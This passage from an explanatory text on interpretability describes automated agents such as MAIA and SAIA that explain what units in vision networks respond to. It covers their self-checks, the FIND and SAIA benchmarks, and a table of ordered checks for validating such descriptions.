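MAIA's performance also depends heavily on the model that runs it. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applied MAIA to 100 units in each of two networks, the first run produced no description for about 10 units in a ResNet-50 and about 20 in a vision transformer. Including repeat runs, the descriptions cost about $65 for the ResNet-50 and $116 for the vision transformer. Some other vision-language models were unsuitable because they failed to write working code or lost track of the pictures in long prompts. *AnyBottle* has since used a shorter version of MAIA's instructions for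 models that researchers run on their own machines.

Artificial functions with known answers can test such agents directly. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, describes a benchmark of this kind, called FIND, and an earlier agent from the same laboratory that could infer a function's overall structure but missed local details. For a family of curve detectors, such a detail might be a gap in the orientations they cover.

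Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a test of the agent's conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, investigates what a whole model relies on to recognise something, such as a teddy bear. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes two sets of picture descriptions. Both sets include teddy bears, but only one includes the attribute SAIA identified. An image generator produces the pictures, and the model under study scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds, with a limit of ten.

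In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model relied on educational settings to detect teddy bears, but exceptions suggested that a child interacting with the bear mattered more. Tests won't always expose a wrong conclusion so clearly. Suppose the model scores 0.9 if a child is interacting with the bear and 0.3 otherwise, and that the generator includes such a child in 80% of classrooms and 20% of other scenes. The average score would be 0.78 for classrooms and 0.42 for other scenes, so a lenient threshold would accept the classroom explanation even though the classroom itself has no effect.

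Li and colleagues measured SAIA's accuracy on 130 test models built with known dependencies of 18 types. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and reduced its score by a set factor if the attribute was missing. SAIA consistently did better than versions without the self-check, and its conclusions improved over successive rounds. It also found that CLIP used classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

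The benchmark is easier than many real cases because each test model has one dependency that a short phrase can describe. SAIA's self-check could also miss a second feature in a polysemantic unit. For the unit that responds to dog noses and metal poles, it might compare only dogs with and without visible noses. The description "dog noses" would then pass, although the check never included a pole. *NeuronScope* (2026) raises a similar objection to methods that give each language-model neuron a single description in one pass, and instead uses several agents to describe polysemantic neurons.

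### An order for the checks

The following checks apply to a unit in a brain or a network. They start with the claim itself and end with interventions, because interventions are hard to interpret without a good account of what the unit responds to.

| Check | Doubt it answers | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State a result that would contradict the description | Could the description be wrong? | Nobody can test the claim yet |
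| 2. Repeat the search with other starting points and image priors | Did the method produce the picture? | Parts that change may come from the prior, or the unit may accept several patterns |
| 3. Sample the whole activation range in more than one dataset | Is the peak typical? | The description covers only strong responses or one dataset |
| 4. Change the proposed feature while holding others constant | Is a correlated feature responsible? | The description names the wrong feature or leaves one out |
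| 5. Predict responses to new stimuli, including moderate ones | Is the description precise enough? | It is too vague or incomplete |
| 6. Compare activity elsewhere for optimised images and natural exemplars | Does the optimised image activate the unit in an unusual way? | The image is a poor guide to normal processing |
| 7. Ablate the unit, then groups of similar units | Does the system use it? | The unit may be unnecessary for that task, or others may replace it |

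If a digital twin selected or synthesised the stimuli, experimenters should show them to the animal before going further, even if a separately built model agrees with the twin. The prediction test also needs a control that uses no description or the wrong one.

In a network, researchers can also trace the weights that feed the unit and try to rebuild it, which neuroscientists can rarely do. If the replacement works on drawn stimuli but fails on photographs, the account has left something out.

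A failed check doesn't always refute the whole description. The gaps between the curve units contradicted the claim that they covered every orientation, but not the claim that each one responds to curves. A unit may also respond exactly as described even if removing it has no effect.
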